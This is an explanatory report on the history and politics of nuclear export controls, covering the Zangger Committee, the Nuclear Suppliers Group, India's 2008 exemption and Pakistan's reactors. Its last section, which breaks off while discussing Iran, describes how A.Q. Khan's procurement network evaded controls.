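# Nuclear export controls in practice: the Zangger Committee, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Khan network

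## What do the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group control, and how did they begin?

Nuclear export controls are the rules by which governments decide what nuclear goods their firms may sell abroad, to whom, and on what conditions. Most of the common rules come from two informal groups of supplier states: the Zangger Committee, which first met in 1971, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which first met in 1975. Neither can bind its members. Each government writes the agreed rules into its own law and grants or refuses its own licences. Suppliers needed common rules because the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since March 1970, restricts the export of a class of equipment that it does not define.

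A nuclear weapon needs either plutonium or uranium rich in the isotope uranium-235, and producing either takes a difficult industrial step. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for many power reactors and to around 90 per cent for most weapons. Plutonium forms inside uranium fuel while a reactor runs, and reprocessing extracts it chemically from the used fuel. Both steps have civilian uses, so suppliers cannot simply treat the equipment as weaponry. But few states own either kind of plant, and *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* (Anthony, Ahlström and Fedchenko, 2007) found an extremely strong correlation between owning one and having worked on nuclear weapons.

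Safeguards are the usual way of living with this overlap. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna check a country's accounts of its nuclear material and visit its plants, to see that nothing has gone to weapons. Article III.2 of the NPT ties exports to that system. Each party promises not to supply nuclear material, or equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material is under safeguards. (A non-nuclear-weapon state is any state other than the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China.)

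The phrase does not specify which equipment it covers. A complete reactor obviously counts, but it is unclear whether a pump or a valve does. An exporter who read the phrase narrowly could therefore take business from a competitor who read it broadly.

### The Zangger Committee

Fifteen states that sold nuclear goods, or expected to, began meeting in Vienna in 1971 to settle the question. Some had joined the NPT and others were about to. Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor, chaired the group, which took his name. In a paper for the 2026 NPT review conference, the Zangger Committee (2026) says it wanted a definition of the equipment and a set of export conditions that would preserve "fair commercial competition". The commercial aim mattered as much as the controls because no government wanted to lose reactor sales by being stricter than its rivals.

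The members agreed two memoranda in 1972. Memorandum A covers nuclear material (natural and depleted uranium, thorium, plutonium and enriched uranium). Memorandum B covers equipment and, in its present form, includes reactors, materials such as heavy water that some reactors need, and plants for making fuel, enriching uranium and reprocessing. The members then published nothing for two years. Sarkar (2019), in *U.S. Policy to Curb West European Nuclear Exports, 1974-1978*, attributes the delay to the Soviet Union's slowness in taking part. Eight governments, including the Soviet one, wrote to the IAEA on 22 August 1974 to say that they would follow the rules, according to the IAEA's *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974), which the agency issued on 3 September.

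Suppose a firm in a member state wants to sell a primary coolant pump, which moves coolant through a reactor, to a country outside the NPT. The firm asks its government for a licence, and officials look for the pump in the annex to Memorandum B, which describes the listed equipment in detail. The committee's rules don't cover ordinary industrial pumps, but a pump designed for a reactor is on the list, so the buyer's government has to meet three conditions.

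The buying state must first promise that nuclear material in the reactor the pump will serve, including the plutonium that forms in the fuel, will not go into an explosive device. It must also have an agreement with the IAEA that puts this material and the pump under safeguards. Finally, it may not pass any of it on to another non-nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty unless that state accepts safeguards on what it receives. People call the two memoranda the trigger list because the sale of a listed item, even a single pump, "triggers" safeguards and brings inspectors to the reactor.

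The sale of a reactor opens only that reactor to inspection, not a second one that the buyer's own engineers built from domestic parts. Most of the suppliers' disputes in the 1970s were about reactors of the second kind.

The conditions apply only to buyers outside the NPT. A non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty has already agreed to accept safeguards on all its nuclear material, so the committee asks only that it use the trigger list when deciding on its own re-exports. According to an official history of the committee in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), members also send one another confidential reports each April on what they have sold, or licensed for sale, to countries outside the treaty.

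The committee still exists and has 39 members (some fact sheets still list 38), all parties to the NPT. Its list has grown much more detailed. In 1984 the members added specifics about gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and in 1994 they made their largest expansion of the enrichment section. In the latest revision, in November 2025, they clarified that the list covers heavy water and deuterium only when the buyer wants them for a reactor.

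### India's test

On 18 May 1974, when the trigger list had been agreed but not yet published, India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert. India had never joined the NPT. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied, and the United States had provided the heavy water the reactor needed to run. Indian scientists separated the plutonium from the used fuel themselves.

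The terms of supply had been loose from the start. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) describes the safeguards on the reactor as lax. Stewart (2025) writes in *Finally a functional regime* that it had none, partly because the two governments made the deal before the IAEA existed. India had promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, and Indian officials called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The US State Department had told Indian officials as early as October 1970 that nobody could distinguish a peaceful explosion from a weapons test, and in February 1972 its analysts predicted that India would call a test peaceful. A month after the explosion, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger admitted to the Canadian foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too.

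Canada supplied CIRUS before the Zangger rules existed, so India's test was not evidence that they had failed. A new sale on the same terms would have broken them. The case for a second body rested on what the rules left out, which had begun to worry American officials before the test. In an interagency report of March 1974, included in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014), officials pointed out that France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the NPT and so stood outside the committee. If French firms sold listed goods without safeguards, other suppliers would have little reason to hold back.

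The committee's list also left out know-how, because Article III.2 covers only material and equipment. A reprocessing plant was on the list, but a supplier could teach a country to build and run one without triggering safeguards. For a country like India, with capable engineers and a reactor already running, that knowledge might well be more valuable than the plant.

Charles Van Doren, a US arms control official, told British diplomats that the committee was not simply widened because its tie to the NPT made it unacceptable to France. Stewart found his explanation in the British archives. Van Doren thought in hindsight that the committee's members might have done better to draft their conclusions without mentioning the treaty.

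### Seven governments in London

Kissinger, like President Nixon, had been dismissive of the NPT. At a staff meeting on 2 August 1974, he said he was reluctant to have the United States "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote", over a danger that threatened other countries at least as much. He wanted those countries to share the burden. Later that month, his advisers offered him a choice between a large, well-publicised conference and a "low visibility" meeting of the most advanced nuclear states, and he chose the smaller meeting. His reason is not recorded, but a smaller group would have made agreement easier. Invitations went only to the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan.

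By December the British, Canadians and Soviets had accepted. The Japanese had not answered, and the West Germans would come if the French did, so the whole plan now depended on France.

French governments stayed away for political and commercial reasons. They had decided nuclear sales case by case since the 1960s, and according to Sarkar, the Gaullists thought that more nuclear-armed states would weaken the two superpowers and give middling powers more room to act. France's share of the reactors exported to the non-communist world rose from 5.5 per cent in 1965–69 to 18 per cent in 1975–79, and West Germany's rose from 7.5 to 20 per cent. To both governments, American calls for restraint sounded like an attempt by the market leader to keep its customers.

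In the talks, though, French diplomats focused mainly on appearances. They did not want to join a "cartel" of nuclear haves, or to "gang up" on countries outside the NPT when France was outside it too. They also did not want to be isolated in a meeting with six other governments.

But Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, president since May 1974, was more worried about the spread of nuclear weapons than his predecessors had been. France depended on the United States for highly enriched uranium, and Kissinger's advisers thought it liked being the only nuclear power on the western European mainland. President Ford made the request to Giscard in person in Martinique that December. Meanwhile, American officials had learned that West Germany was about to sell Brazil a range of nuclear technology under safeguards they thought too weak, and they could not get the West Germans to join talks without the French.

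In April 1975 Kissinger settled the matter by promising the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, that the group would decide everything by consensus, that its decisions would not affect contracts already signed, and that its meetings would be informal and confidential. The seven met in London on 25 April, and outsiders later called them the London Club.

Those terms limited what the group could do. Under consensus any member can block a rule, and French officials had said openly that the outcome would be "the least common denominator". George Vest, who negotiated for the Americans, replied that this was the nature of such exercises. Because signed contracts were exempt, the group could not deal with the sales that most worried Washington, such as a French reprocessing plant for Pakistan, and American diplomats had to take those up with each supplier separately. Still, it is hard to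 see what else Kissinger could have offered. A stricter group without France would have lost West Germany and probably Japan, and would have had much the same gap as the Zangger Committee.

### The first guidelines

The seven suppliers finished their guidelines in November 1975. A supplier would sell listed items only if the buyer's government promised not to use them for any nuclear explosive, which ruled out India's argument that its explosive was peaceful. The items had to be under IAEA safeguards and physically protected against theft. A buyer needed the supplier's consent to enrich uranium above 20 per cent in an imported plant, and had to give assurances about passing goods on. The suppliers promised "restraint" in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology, without specifying how much, and agreed to consult one another about sensitive cases.

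The two-page list that went with the guidelines started from the Zangger list and added technology, including the know-how for running a gas centrifuge plant. The guidelines were also broader than the Zangger rules because they covered sales to every non-nuclear-weapon state, including those in the NPT. France did the most to weaken the guidelines, but it also helped to broaden them in this way. It had refused to sign the treaty, and its officials would not accept rules that treated buyers differently depending on whether they had signed it. Stewart records that they sought confirmation that NPT members and non-members would face the same terms.

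The seven did not agree on whether to require inspection of plants they had not supplied, such as a buyer's second reactor. Canadian officials, mindful of the recent Indian test, wanted full-scope safeguards, which would require a buyer to open all its nuclear material and plants to inspection before it could import anything on the list. The alternative was to inspect only what the supplier had sold and what came out of it. At the September 1975 meeting, the French called the Canadian plan "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations", which was accurate, since NPT members accept this kind of inspection.

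Several compromises failed, including one the British explored that summer. Under their idea, if material from an inspected reactor passed through another plant, that plant would come under inspection too. French officials argued that a version of this would give the Canadians nearly everything they wanted. That might have been true where a country ran all its plants together, but a government could have avoided inspection of a separate line fed with its own uranium.

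British officials believed before that meeting that four of the seven members supported full-scope safeguards and that two more would agree if France did. The United States was one of the four and had included the substance of the idea in its original proposals, but Kissinger would not press it and risk losing the French. President Carter's diplomats reversed that policy in 1977 and lobbied hard for full-scope safeguards. By then Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia had joined, bringing the group to fifteen, and most members were in favour. The French still refused and talked of leaving. The West Germans now refused too, which suggests that the British had been optimistic in 1975 about how willingly West Germany would follow if France changed its position.

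Vest told Kissinger that the guidelines had closed "many of the loopholes" in earlier agreements between suppliers and buyers, but would not stop a country from developing the technology itself. Stewart judges the group of the 1970s more harshly, as an incomplete regime that failed to solve problems its members already knew about. The two judgements are compatible, but the events of the following decade make Stewart's more useful. The members had set aside both full-scope safeguards and controls on dual-use goods, the "grey area" items that have ordinary industrial uses but can also serve a weapons programme. In 1976 British officials learned that Pakistan might be trying to buy electrical inverters suited to gas centrifuges, and inverters were not on the list. The group held its last meeting of the decade in September 1977, and its members did not adopt full-scope safeguards or dual-use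 controls until 1992.

### The buyers' objection

Countries that hoped to import nuclear technology disliked the London group from the start. Article IV of the NPT gives every party a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge for peaceful use, and non-nuclear-weapon states had given up the bomb partly in return for that right. But a few exporters, one of which had not signed the treaty, were meeting in secret to add conditions that were not in it. Iran, Brazil and Yugoslavia were among the governments that called this a breach of Article IV. In April 1977 the Shah of Iran hosted a conference near Persepolis at which developing countries, and nuclear companies with complaints of their own, attacked American policy.

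The suppliers' first answer was to publish. State Department officials had hesitated, because the text would show the world that it lacked full-scope safeguards, but they cared more about ending talk of a secret cartel. The group sent its guidelines to the IAEA in January 1978 and the agency released them in February. (Anthony and colleagues date the adoption of the guidelines to September 1977, which is when the members agreed to make them public.)

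The suppliers still argue that without rules they trusted, governments would ban sensitive exports altogether, and importers would get less. In its own account, also in the *Briefing Book*, the NSG stresses that it takes no collective decisions on licences and that its members must give the same assurances when they import from one another. It adds that members have refused listed items to few NPT parties, and that almost all refusals concerned states with nuclear programmes outside safeguards.

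Reitmann notes in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025) that two United Nations reviews in 2022 contained no evidence that export controls needlessly hinder peaceful trade. One of the reviews was specifically about undue restrictions on exports to developing countries. By Reitmann's figures, controls of all kinds covered about 2 per cent of European Union exports that year, and governments blocked 0.04 per cent.

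These numbers are reassuring about ordinary trade, but they don't fully answer the complaint. Nuclear goods are a small share of European exports, so a low overall refusal rate is little evidence of how often they are refused, and no count of refusals includes orders that buyers never placed because they expected a refusal. The NSG still meets in private, which makes its claims hard to check. Much of the objection was also about who writes the rules, and on that the suppliers have conceded less. The group has grown from seven governments to 48, but existing members admit new ones by consensus, and a country that only buys has no vote.

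The Zangger Committee has met less resistance than the NSG because it can say that it only interprets the NPT, which nearly every state has joined. A committee of the 1990 NPT review conference praised the Zangger Committee's work and urged all states to adopt its requirements. When British officials wanted common controls on centrifuge components in 1981, they took the proposal to the Zangger Committee rather than the NSG, in part because developing countries were less likely to call it a club of nuclear haves. The two bodies now have nearly identical control lists and most of the same member governments, which have nonetheless kept them separate.

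## How have the suppliers' rules changed since 1977, and what exceptions were made?

When the London group met in September 1977, its last meeting of the 1970s, several governments, including West Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union, wanted it to continue, but its members did not hold another full meeting until March 1991. Stewart, using recently opened British files, attributes the gap to France's refusal of full-scope safeguards and to a change of priorities in Washington.

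By the end of June 1977 French officials had said that they would oppose further meetings. They argued that developing countries would suspect the suppliers of planning to change the guidelines they had just finished. The French also told the British that they would not block a meeting if everyone else wanted one, but could not see what it would achieve. Their doubt was reasonable, because the main unresolved issue was full-scope safeguards, which France itself opposed.

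President Carter, who took office in January 1977, cared most about reprocessing. He ended American plans for civilian reprocessing and wanted other countries to give it up too. His officials proposed a large international study of the nuclear fuel cycle, hoping to persuade other governments that they could do without reprocessing. Joseph Nye, who ran Carter's non-proliferation policy, later told Stewart that the study had kicked the question of full-scope safeguards "into the long grass". It ended in the early 1980s without finding a technical fix for proliferation or showing that reprocessing was useless. By then nobody was pressing to bring the suppliers back together.

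Some cooperation continued without the meetings. Hibbs (2017), in *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group*, describes how American and Soviet officials pursued a West German exporter who was sending Soviet heavy water to India and Pakistan under false declarations. The Soviet government then cracked down on officials in Ukraine who were shipping heavy water in lots just under 1,000 kilograms, the amount at which the trigger list applied. But these efforts only enforced existing rules. The two governments could not add items to every supplier's list, and Pakistan was buying items that were not on any list.

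### Pakistan's inverters

American officials pressed the French directly to cancel their contract to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant. In January 1977 British officials thought the French had gone as far as they could in signalling that they would cancel, and that Pakistan would not give way before its election in March. Stewart dates the French decision to that month.

The cancellation closed one route to a weapon, but Pakistan was already working on another, uranium enrichment. In 1974 the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan passed his government centrifuge designs from Urenco, a European enrichment company. By Stewart's account, he returned to Pakistan the next year to run the enrichment programme. By 1977 he was buying parts from Urenco's suppliers in Europe. Most were dual-use goods, which the firms could sell without a nuclear export licence.

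Inverters, which control the frequency of an electrical supply, were a typical case. Lifts and many other machines use them, but only certain high-frequency models suit a centrifuge plant. Pakistan's apparent interest in inverters in 1976 led British officials to infer that it was building centrifuges, but they did not decide to put inverters under export control until October 1978. A Department of Trade official agreed only because it seemed "the only practicable way of preventing this export". He doubted that the control would work, worried about its effect on other trade, and wanted officials to refuse a licence only where use in a centrifuge was both possible and likely.

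A British ban would have achieved little if Pakistan could order the same goods elsewhere. British diplomats therefore approached the five countries they believed made suitable inverters (the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland), then six more that might be able to make them. They did not approach a longer list of possible makers, which included the Soviet Union, India, China and Brazil. American diplomats were running their own campaign against Pakistan's programme at the time, but it concentrated on reprocessing.

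Stewart argues that if the NSG had kept meeting, it would probably have become a key forum for coordinating controls on what Pakistan and Iraq were buying. The claim is harder to accept for the first years than for the 1980s. The group met twice in 1977, when the British already knew about the inverters, but its members did not seriously discuss dual-use goods. British officials also had reasons to avoid the group. They feared above all that Pakistan would move closer to the Soviet Union, so they were wary of giving Soviet officials information to exploit, and the French preferred informal approaches. Half of the delay also occurred in London, where officials took two years after the first warning to decide to act. Pakistan had working centrifuges by 1978, so even an agreement that year would have come late.

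Pakistan and Iraq kept buying through the 1980s, however, while governments adopted dual-use controls separately and unevenly. A firm might need a licence to export something that a competitor in a neighbouring country could ship freely. Regular meetings would have given officials a chance to notice and fix these differences, though members would still have had to be willing to do so.

### Iraq and the reforms of 1992

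Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted full-scope safeguards. IAEA inspectors visited the sites it declared, while its government imported dual-use goods and diverted them to a secret weapons programme elsewhere. The programme was discovered after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

Most accounts, including Stewart's, treat the discovery as the main reason the NSG became active again. The dates do not fit this perfectly, because the members met in The Hague in March 1991 and inspectors only began uncovering the full programme that May. Carlton Thorne, the official who chaired the working group on dual-use goods, said that the problem "was not suddenly discovered", and credited the war with the support needed to reach early agreement. Delegates at the 1990 NPT review conference had already called for full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply.

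France had also changed its position. By March 1991 its officials were ready to accept full-scope safeguards, and in June France announced that it would join the NPT, which it did in August 1992. Staying outside the treaty made less sense after the Cold War and weakened France's influence on disarmament. French membership also meant that every NSG member would be in the treaty, so the new rule would not interrupt trade among them.

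The members adopted the reforms in Warsaw in April 1992. The first reform made full-scope safeguards a condition for selling anything on the trigger list to a non-nuclear-weapon state. To buy a reactor, India or Pakistan would now have to open even the plants that made material for weapons to inspectors. The members allowed two exceptions. A supplier could still sell what was essential to the safety of an existing plant, and it could honour agreements made before the rule.

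The suppliers belatedly responded to India by requiring full-scope safeguards, which would not have stopped Iraq because it already had them. They responded to Iraq with the dual-use list, which Thorne's working group drew up in four meetings over nine months. The list covers industrial goods such as certain valves, pumps and lasers, and most entries include technical thresholds so that only the more advanced models need a licence.

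Unlike a trigger-list sale, a dual-use sale does not automatically bring in inspectors, so officials have to judge the risk. If a textile company orders high-frequency inverters, they ask whether a textile company would need that model, whether the buyer has been involved in secret procurement before, and whether its country's export controls are good enough to stop the goods from being re-exported. They can also refuse an unlisted item if they have reason to think it is meant for a weapons programme. After Iraq, a buyer's membership of the NPT was no longer enough for approval, and in 1994 the members added a general principle that a government should approve a sale only when satisfied that it would not contribute to proliferation.

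Under the third reform, members tell each other when they refuse an export. If Sweden turns down an order for a listed pump, it notifies the other members. If the buyer then tries an Italian firm, Italian officials consult the Swedish government before deciding. Without this system, a determined buyer could go from country to country until one approved the sale. The first notices circulated too slowly, so members moved to a computerised system in the mid-1990s.

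For nearly two more decades, the members could agree only to exercise "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, a gap that dated from the 1970s. They now apply further conditions, including, according to Reitmann, that the buyer has an Additional Protocol. This agreement gives the IAEA more information and wider access than ordinary safeguards do.

### Russia's sales and India's exemption

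The new rule soon led to a dispute over India. Russia wanted to sell India power reactors and said that a 1988 agreement between the two governments predated the full-scope requirement. American officials asked to see a commercial contract. Russia did not produce one, but the sale went ahead. Critics in the group thought that the 1988 document was only a legal framework for cooperation and did not specify any reactors to deliver.

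In 2001 Russia used the other exception and shipped fuel to two American-built reactors at Tarapur, saying that their safety required it. Hibbs reports that nearly every other member considered this a breach. Russia suspended the shipments in 2004 and resumed them in 2006, this time with little opposition, because the United States had by then decided it also wanted to trade with India.

In 2005 Washington and New Delhi announced that they would negotiate a nuclear cooperation agreement, but American firms could not use it unless the NSG changed its rules. The US government at first considered asking for an exception based on criteria that India would have to meet. In the end the United States, France and Russia, all hoping to sell India reactors, insisted on an exception for India alone. Several members had reservations, but American diplomats pressed them hard, and in September 2008 the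 group approved the exception by consensus. For years afterwards, Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were the most prominent critics of further concessions.

The decision lets members sell India trigger-list goods for civilian use under safeguards, even though India's military plants remain closed to inspectors. It also lifts the usual conditions on dual-use sales. In return, India promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, open the civilian plants to the IAEA, conclude an Additional Protocol, follow the NSG's guidelines in its own exports and continue its moratorium on nuclear tests.

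Supporters of the exemption could point out that the old policy had not made India give anything up. India tested weapons again in 1998, after more than twenty years of restrictions, and was not going to disarm to buy reactors. It had advanced nuclear technology that it could export, so its promise to follow the guidelines was useful. Inspectors would also see more of India's nuclear industry than before, and the members did not have to recognise India as a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT.

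But India gave up very little. It was already observing a moratorium on tests, and it decided which plants to call civilian. Imported uranium can also help a weapons programme indirectly, because each tonne burned in a power reactor frees a tonne of Indian uranium for other uses. Reitmann also notes the criticism that nuclear material still passes between the civilian and military sides. Non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT had accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities in return for access to nuclear trade, while India kept its weapons and got much the same access on easier terms.

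The sponsors' motives explain why the terms were so easy, though they don't settle the argument. The Bush administration saw India as a counterweight to China, and the commercial hopes were large. Westinghouse, an American reactor builder, later negotiated the outline of a six-reactor sale that may have been worth more than 20 billion dollars. Criteria that any country could try to meet would have been easier to defend than an exception for India alone, and they would have given the members an answer when China asked for equal treatment for Pakistan. The exemption is also hard to revoke, because that would need a consensus and India has friends in the group.

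### China's reactors in Pakistan

China had already sold Pakistan two power reactors at Chashma when it joined the NSG in 2004. It told the other members that it would keep supplying fuel for those reactors and did not mention plans to sell more. In 2006, Pakistani officials said that China intended to sell more reactors but would not announce this until the American agreement with India had been approved.

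In 2010 China said it would build two more reactors at Chashma, and that the full-scope rule did not apply because an earlier nuclear trade agreement with Pakistan covered them. The United States has formally disputed this claim since. China has never shown the group a contract for the two reactors, just as Russia never showed one for India. China has gone on to build more plants at Chashma and Karachi.

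China's argument depends on what counts as an existing agreement. The exception makes sense for a supplier that had signed a contract and would otherwise have had to break it. If a general promise to cooperate is enough, an old agreement can cover any number of reactors for as long as the two governments like, and the rule no longer limits that supplier. China's failure to mention the new reactors in 2004 also makes it harder to believe that it had already committed to them.

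The reactors pose less direct danger than the dispute might suggest, because the deals put them under IAEA safeguards. But the 1992 rule was meant to deny civilian reactors to countries that kept other nuclear plants closed to inspectors, and Pakistan got the reactors anyway. China had its own strategic reasons for the sales, among them port access on the Arabian Sea, and was planning them before the 2008 Indian exemption. The exemption didn't cause the sales, but it made them much harder to oppose. Hibbs found that by 2017 members were no longer actively pursuing the matter at NSG meetings.

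### The membership deadlock

India can already import nuclear goods, but it has no say in the rules. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2016) wrote that most members evidently saw the trade exemption as a smaller step than membership, which would let India shape the rules and support its claim to equal status with the great powers. The Indian think tank CAPSS (2026) lists strategic legitimacy and access to advanced technology among India's aims. In *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*, Hibbs (2024) doubts that membership would add much to India's trade.

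The members had agreed in 2001 on five factors to consider when a country applies. Full compliance with the NPT is one, but the text does not make it an absolute requirement. India and Pakistan both applied in 2016. John Kerry, the US secretary of state, wrote to the other members that June, calling India a "like-minded" state that deserved to join. Four days later China's ambassador in Vienna objected even to a formal discussion. In his letter, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Suppliers Divided on Indian Bid*, he called NPT membership "one of the prerequisite factors".

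Accounts differ on whether China was the only objector. Diplomatic sources in Business Standard's *India's NSG dream hits the Great Wall of China (Roundup)* named seven other governments that upheld the objection at the June plenary in Seoul, including Brazil, South Africa, Norway and Turkey. Hibbs thinks American lobbying may have overcome nearly all the resistance except China's by the end of that year. Both accounts could be true, but governments that give way under pressure have not necessarily changed their minds. By 2024 a significant number of members opposed admitting either country.

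A new member could also use the consensus rule against its rival. Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat and former NSG chair, got India to agree in principle that it would not block Pakistan later. His plan failed. One government objected to the procedure, and others thought it favoured India. Pakistan and China called for criteria that would apply to every applicant outside the NPT, while India wanted to be judged on its own record. China then said publicly that India would have to join the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which would mean disarming. The same condition would keep out Pakistan, China's ally, so many members concluded that China was not serious about admitting Pakistan either.

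By late 2024 the group had admitted no new members since 2018, and Jordan and Namibia were also waiting to join. Officials told Hibbs that neither India nor China was pressing for a decision. The officials had doubts about both India and Pakistan. One said that India "has been difficult" in the other export control groups it has joined, and Pakistan has little record of running nuclear trade controls.

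The group has since said less in public about the applications. After the 2017 plenary in Bern, members said they had "discussed the NSG relationship with India", South Asian Voices reported. *Chair's Statement, Plenary Meeting of the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (South Africa's Department of International Relations and Cooperation, 2025), four short paragraphs on the July 2025 meeting in Cape Town, does not mention India, Pakistan or new members. Neither does *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (Tropepi, 2026), a summary of the group's recent work that Argentina, the current chair, gave to the NPT review conference in May 2026. Members may still be discussing the applications in private.

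Trade with India has gone ahead without membership, though more slowly than the sponsors of the exemption hoped. India has nuclear agreements with at least ten NSG suppliers, and Australia and Canada have cleared the way for uranium sales. But none of the twelve reactors India planned with American and French firms had materialized by 2024. Officials from the supplier countries mainly blamed India's rules on who pays for an accident. In December 2025 India's parliament passed a new nuclear law, the SHANTI bill. The EurAsian Times' *China's "Nuclear Veto" Remains India's Greatest NSG Obstacle* predicts that the law will make entry much easier for American firms and please French ones. Any resulting reactor sales would take place under the 2008 exemption, and China could not veto them.

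### Consensus among rivals

The group's consensus rule does more to preserve the written guidelines than to make members follow them. Russia, China and the United States can each block a new rule, a new member or the repeal of an old rule, but none of them can block another's exports. The group also has no procedure for ruling that a member has broken the guidelines. A supplier that wants an exception can ask for one, as the United States did for India, but every member must agree. It can also announce that an existing exception covers the sale, as Russia and China did, and its critics can only object.

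Members continue to update the control lists, and agreed changes in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In 2024 they also finished a five-year review of enrichment technology and decided that the rules on it needed no change. In 2017 officials were broadly confident that no member would knowingly approve a trigger-list sale to a weapons programme. That judgement predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but nothing in the later accounts contradicts it.

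China has taken the importers' old complaint to the United Nations. *Non-proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) describes three General Assembly resolutions that China put forward on access to technology for peaceful uses. They passed in 2021, 2022 and 2024 with growing support, and developing countries have used the debates to criticise export controls, including those of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, to which China belongs.

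The decline in information-sharing may do more harm than the public quarrels. Reitmann reports that members now share less because governments do not want to give sensitive intelligence to rivals. Members have also not agreed to let the IAEA see their export refusals, because some worry about commercial secrets. This harms dual-use controls most, because a single order for pumps or inverters often looks innocent until officials learn that another country has already turned the buyer down.

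## How did the Khan network get past export controls, and what did interdiction achieve?

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had studied in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven, first got access to centrifuge designs through his job. In May 1972 he joined a Dutch laboratory that was a subcontractor for the enrichment company Urenco. Within a week he was visiting Urenco's plant at Almelo with his employers' consent, though he had no clearance. Laufer (2005), in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, dates his best opportunity to late 1974, when Urenco's Dutch partner asked him to translate German centrifuge designs and left him alone with them for 16 days. He had written to Pakistan's prime minister in September 1974, four months after India's nuclear test, to offer his help.

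Dutch intelligence officers were already watching Khan because he kept asking about things outside his own work. In October 1975 the laboratory moved him off enrichment. In December he left for Pakistan with copied blueprints and contact details for nearly 100 firms that supplied centrifuge parts and materials. Twice in the following years, American intelligence officials persuaded the Dutch not to arrest him so they could keep monitoring him. A Dutch court convicted him of nuclear espionage in his absence in 1983, but he won an appeal in 1985 because he had not received a proper summons. Prosecutors did not bring the charges again.

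Khan took advantage of the lack of controls on dual-use goods to buy inverters and other items for Pakistan. In the mid-1980s he began to sell as well as buy. Pakistan was moving to a faster centrifuge, which left him with surplus parts for the older model, and he reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed. Western intelligence services apparently missed the change. They knew he was buying but assumed everything was for Pakistan.

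### How the orders got through

By the time Khan was selling to Libya, he had associates on four continents. Fitzpatrick (2007), in *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks*, counted at least 30 foreign companies and middlemen that had done business with Khan, and noted that some of the middlemen started deals of their own. Fitzpatrick also pointed out that the trade was often not explicitly illegal. A European firm that sold an unlisted machine part to a trading company in Dubai might break no law, regardless of what the customer then did with the part.

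Libya's order, the best documented, was for 10,000 centrifuges, each with about a hundred different components, or roughly a million parts. Albright and Hinderstein, in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, describe about half a dozen main workshops in Africa, Asia and the Middle East, each making only certain parts. Turkish workshops assembled motors and power supplies from European components. Tradefin, a South African company, built equipment for handling the uranium gas. In Malaysia, a company called SCOPE signed a $13 million contract in December 2001 to make 25,000 components. Its customer was B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who was Khan's chief lieutenant. SCOPE's representatives later said they had thought the parts were for the oil and gas industry.

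The workshops sent their goods to Dubai with false end-user certificates, the documents that state who will use an export and for what. Khan's associates repackaged the goods there and shipped them to Libya. Dubai's free zone had few meaningful checks, and most of the items that inspectors later found in Libya had passed through it. An official in the exporting country might see only an order for industrial parts from an ordinary-looking trading firm.

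Turkey and South Africa belonged to the NSG, which helped the network because companies there could import from other member states with almost no checks on what the goods were for. Longer control lists would have helped little in either country, because officials were not enforcing the rules they already had. They would also have helped little in Malaysia, which was outside the group and had weak export controls.

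### What governments knew

Pakistan's government has always maintained that Khan acted alone, and he said the same in his confession, but many experts doubt it. He made at least 13 trips to North Korea, some with military personnel from his laboratory. Defence programmes were exempt from Pakistan's normal export controls. In 1999 the government published an advertisement on export procedures that listed gas centrifuges among the equipment for sale. Khan claimed that General Jehangir Karamat, a former army chief, had known of a deal to trade enrichment help for North Korean missile technology, but Karamat denied it.

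President Pervez Musharraf also denied that the state had known. But he admitted that Khan's suspected dealings were a critical factor in the decision to remove Khan from the laboratory in March 2001, so the government had suspicions by then at the latest. Shipments to Libya continued for more than two years afterwards.

None of this proves that anyone in government ordered the sales. Fitzpatrick thinks Khan was both an official and a businessman, to varying degrees, and that official complicity varied from deal to deal. That seems the most plausible reading, because a swap that brought Pakistan missile technology would be hard to explain as private enterprise, while the Libyan sales earned Khan and his partners a great deal of money. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question Khan in person, and he died in 2021.

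Albright and Hinderstein also blame the United States, which they say too often put other priorities ahead of stopping Khan. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Washington wanted Pakistan's help and imposed no meaningful sanctions over its enrichment plant. Little came of two later leads. By the early 1990s Western agencies suspected that Pakistan was helping Iran build centrifuges, and in 1995 inspectors in Iraq found a memo describing a 1990 offer from Khan to sell a bomb design and help with enrichment. The Iraqis had apparently suspected a trap and turned it down.

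### Iran

Iran was the first major customer. Iranian officials showed inspectors a handwritten page recording a foreign intermediary's 1987 offer (IAEA, 2006). The offer covered a disassembled centrifuge with drawings, plans for a complete plant, and materials for 2,000 centrifuges. Iran told the IAEA in 2007 that the network had delivered only drawings and some components of two disassembled centrifuges in 1987.

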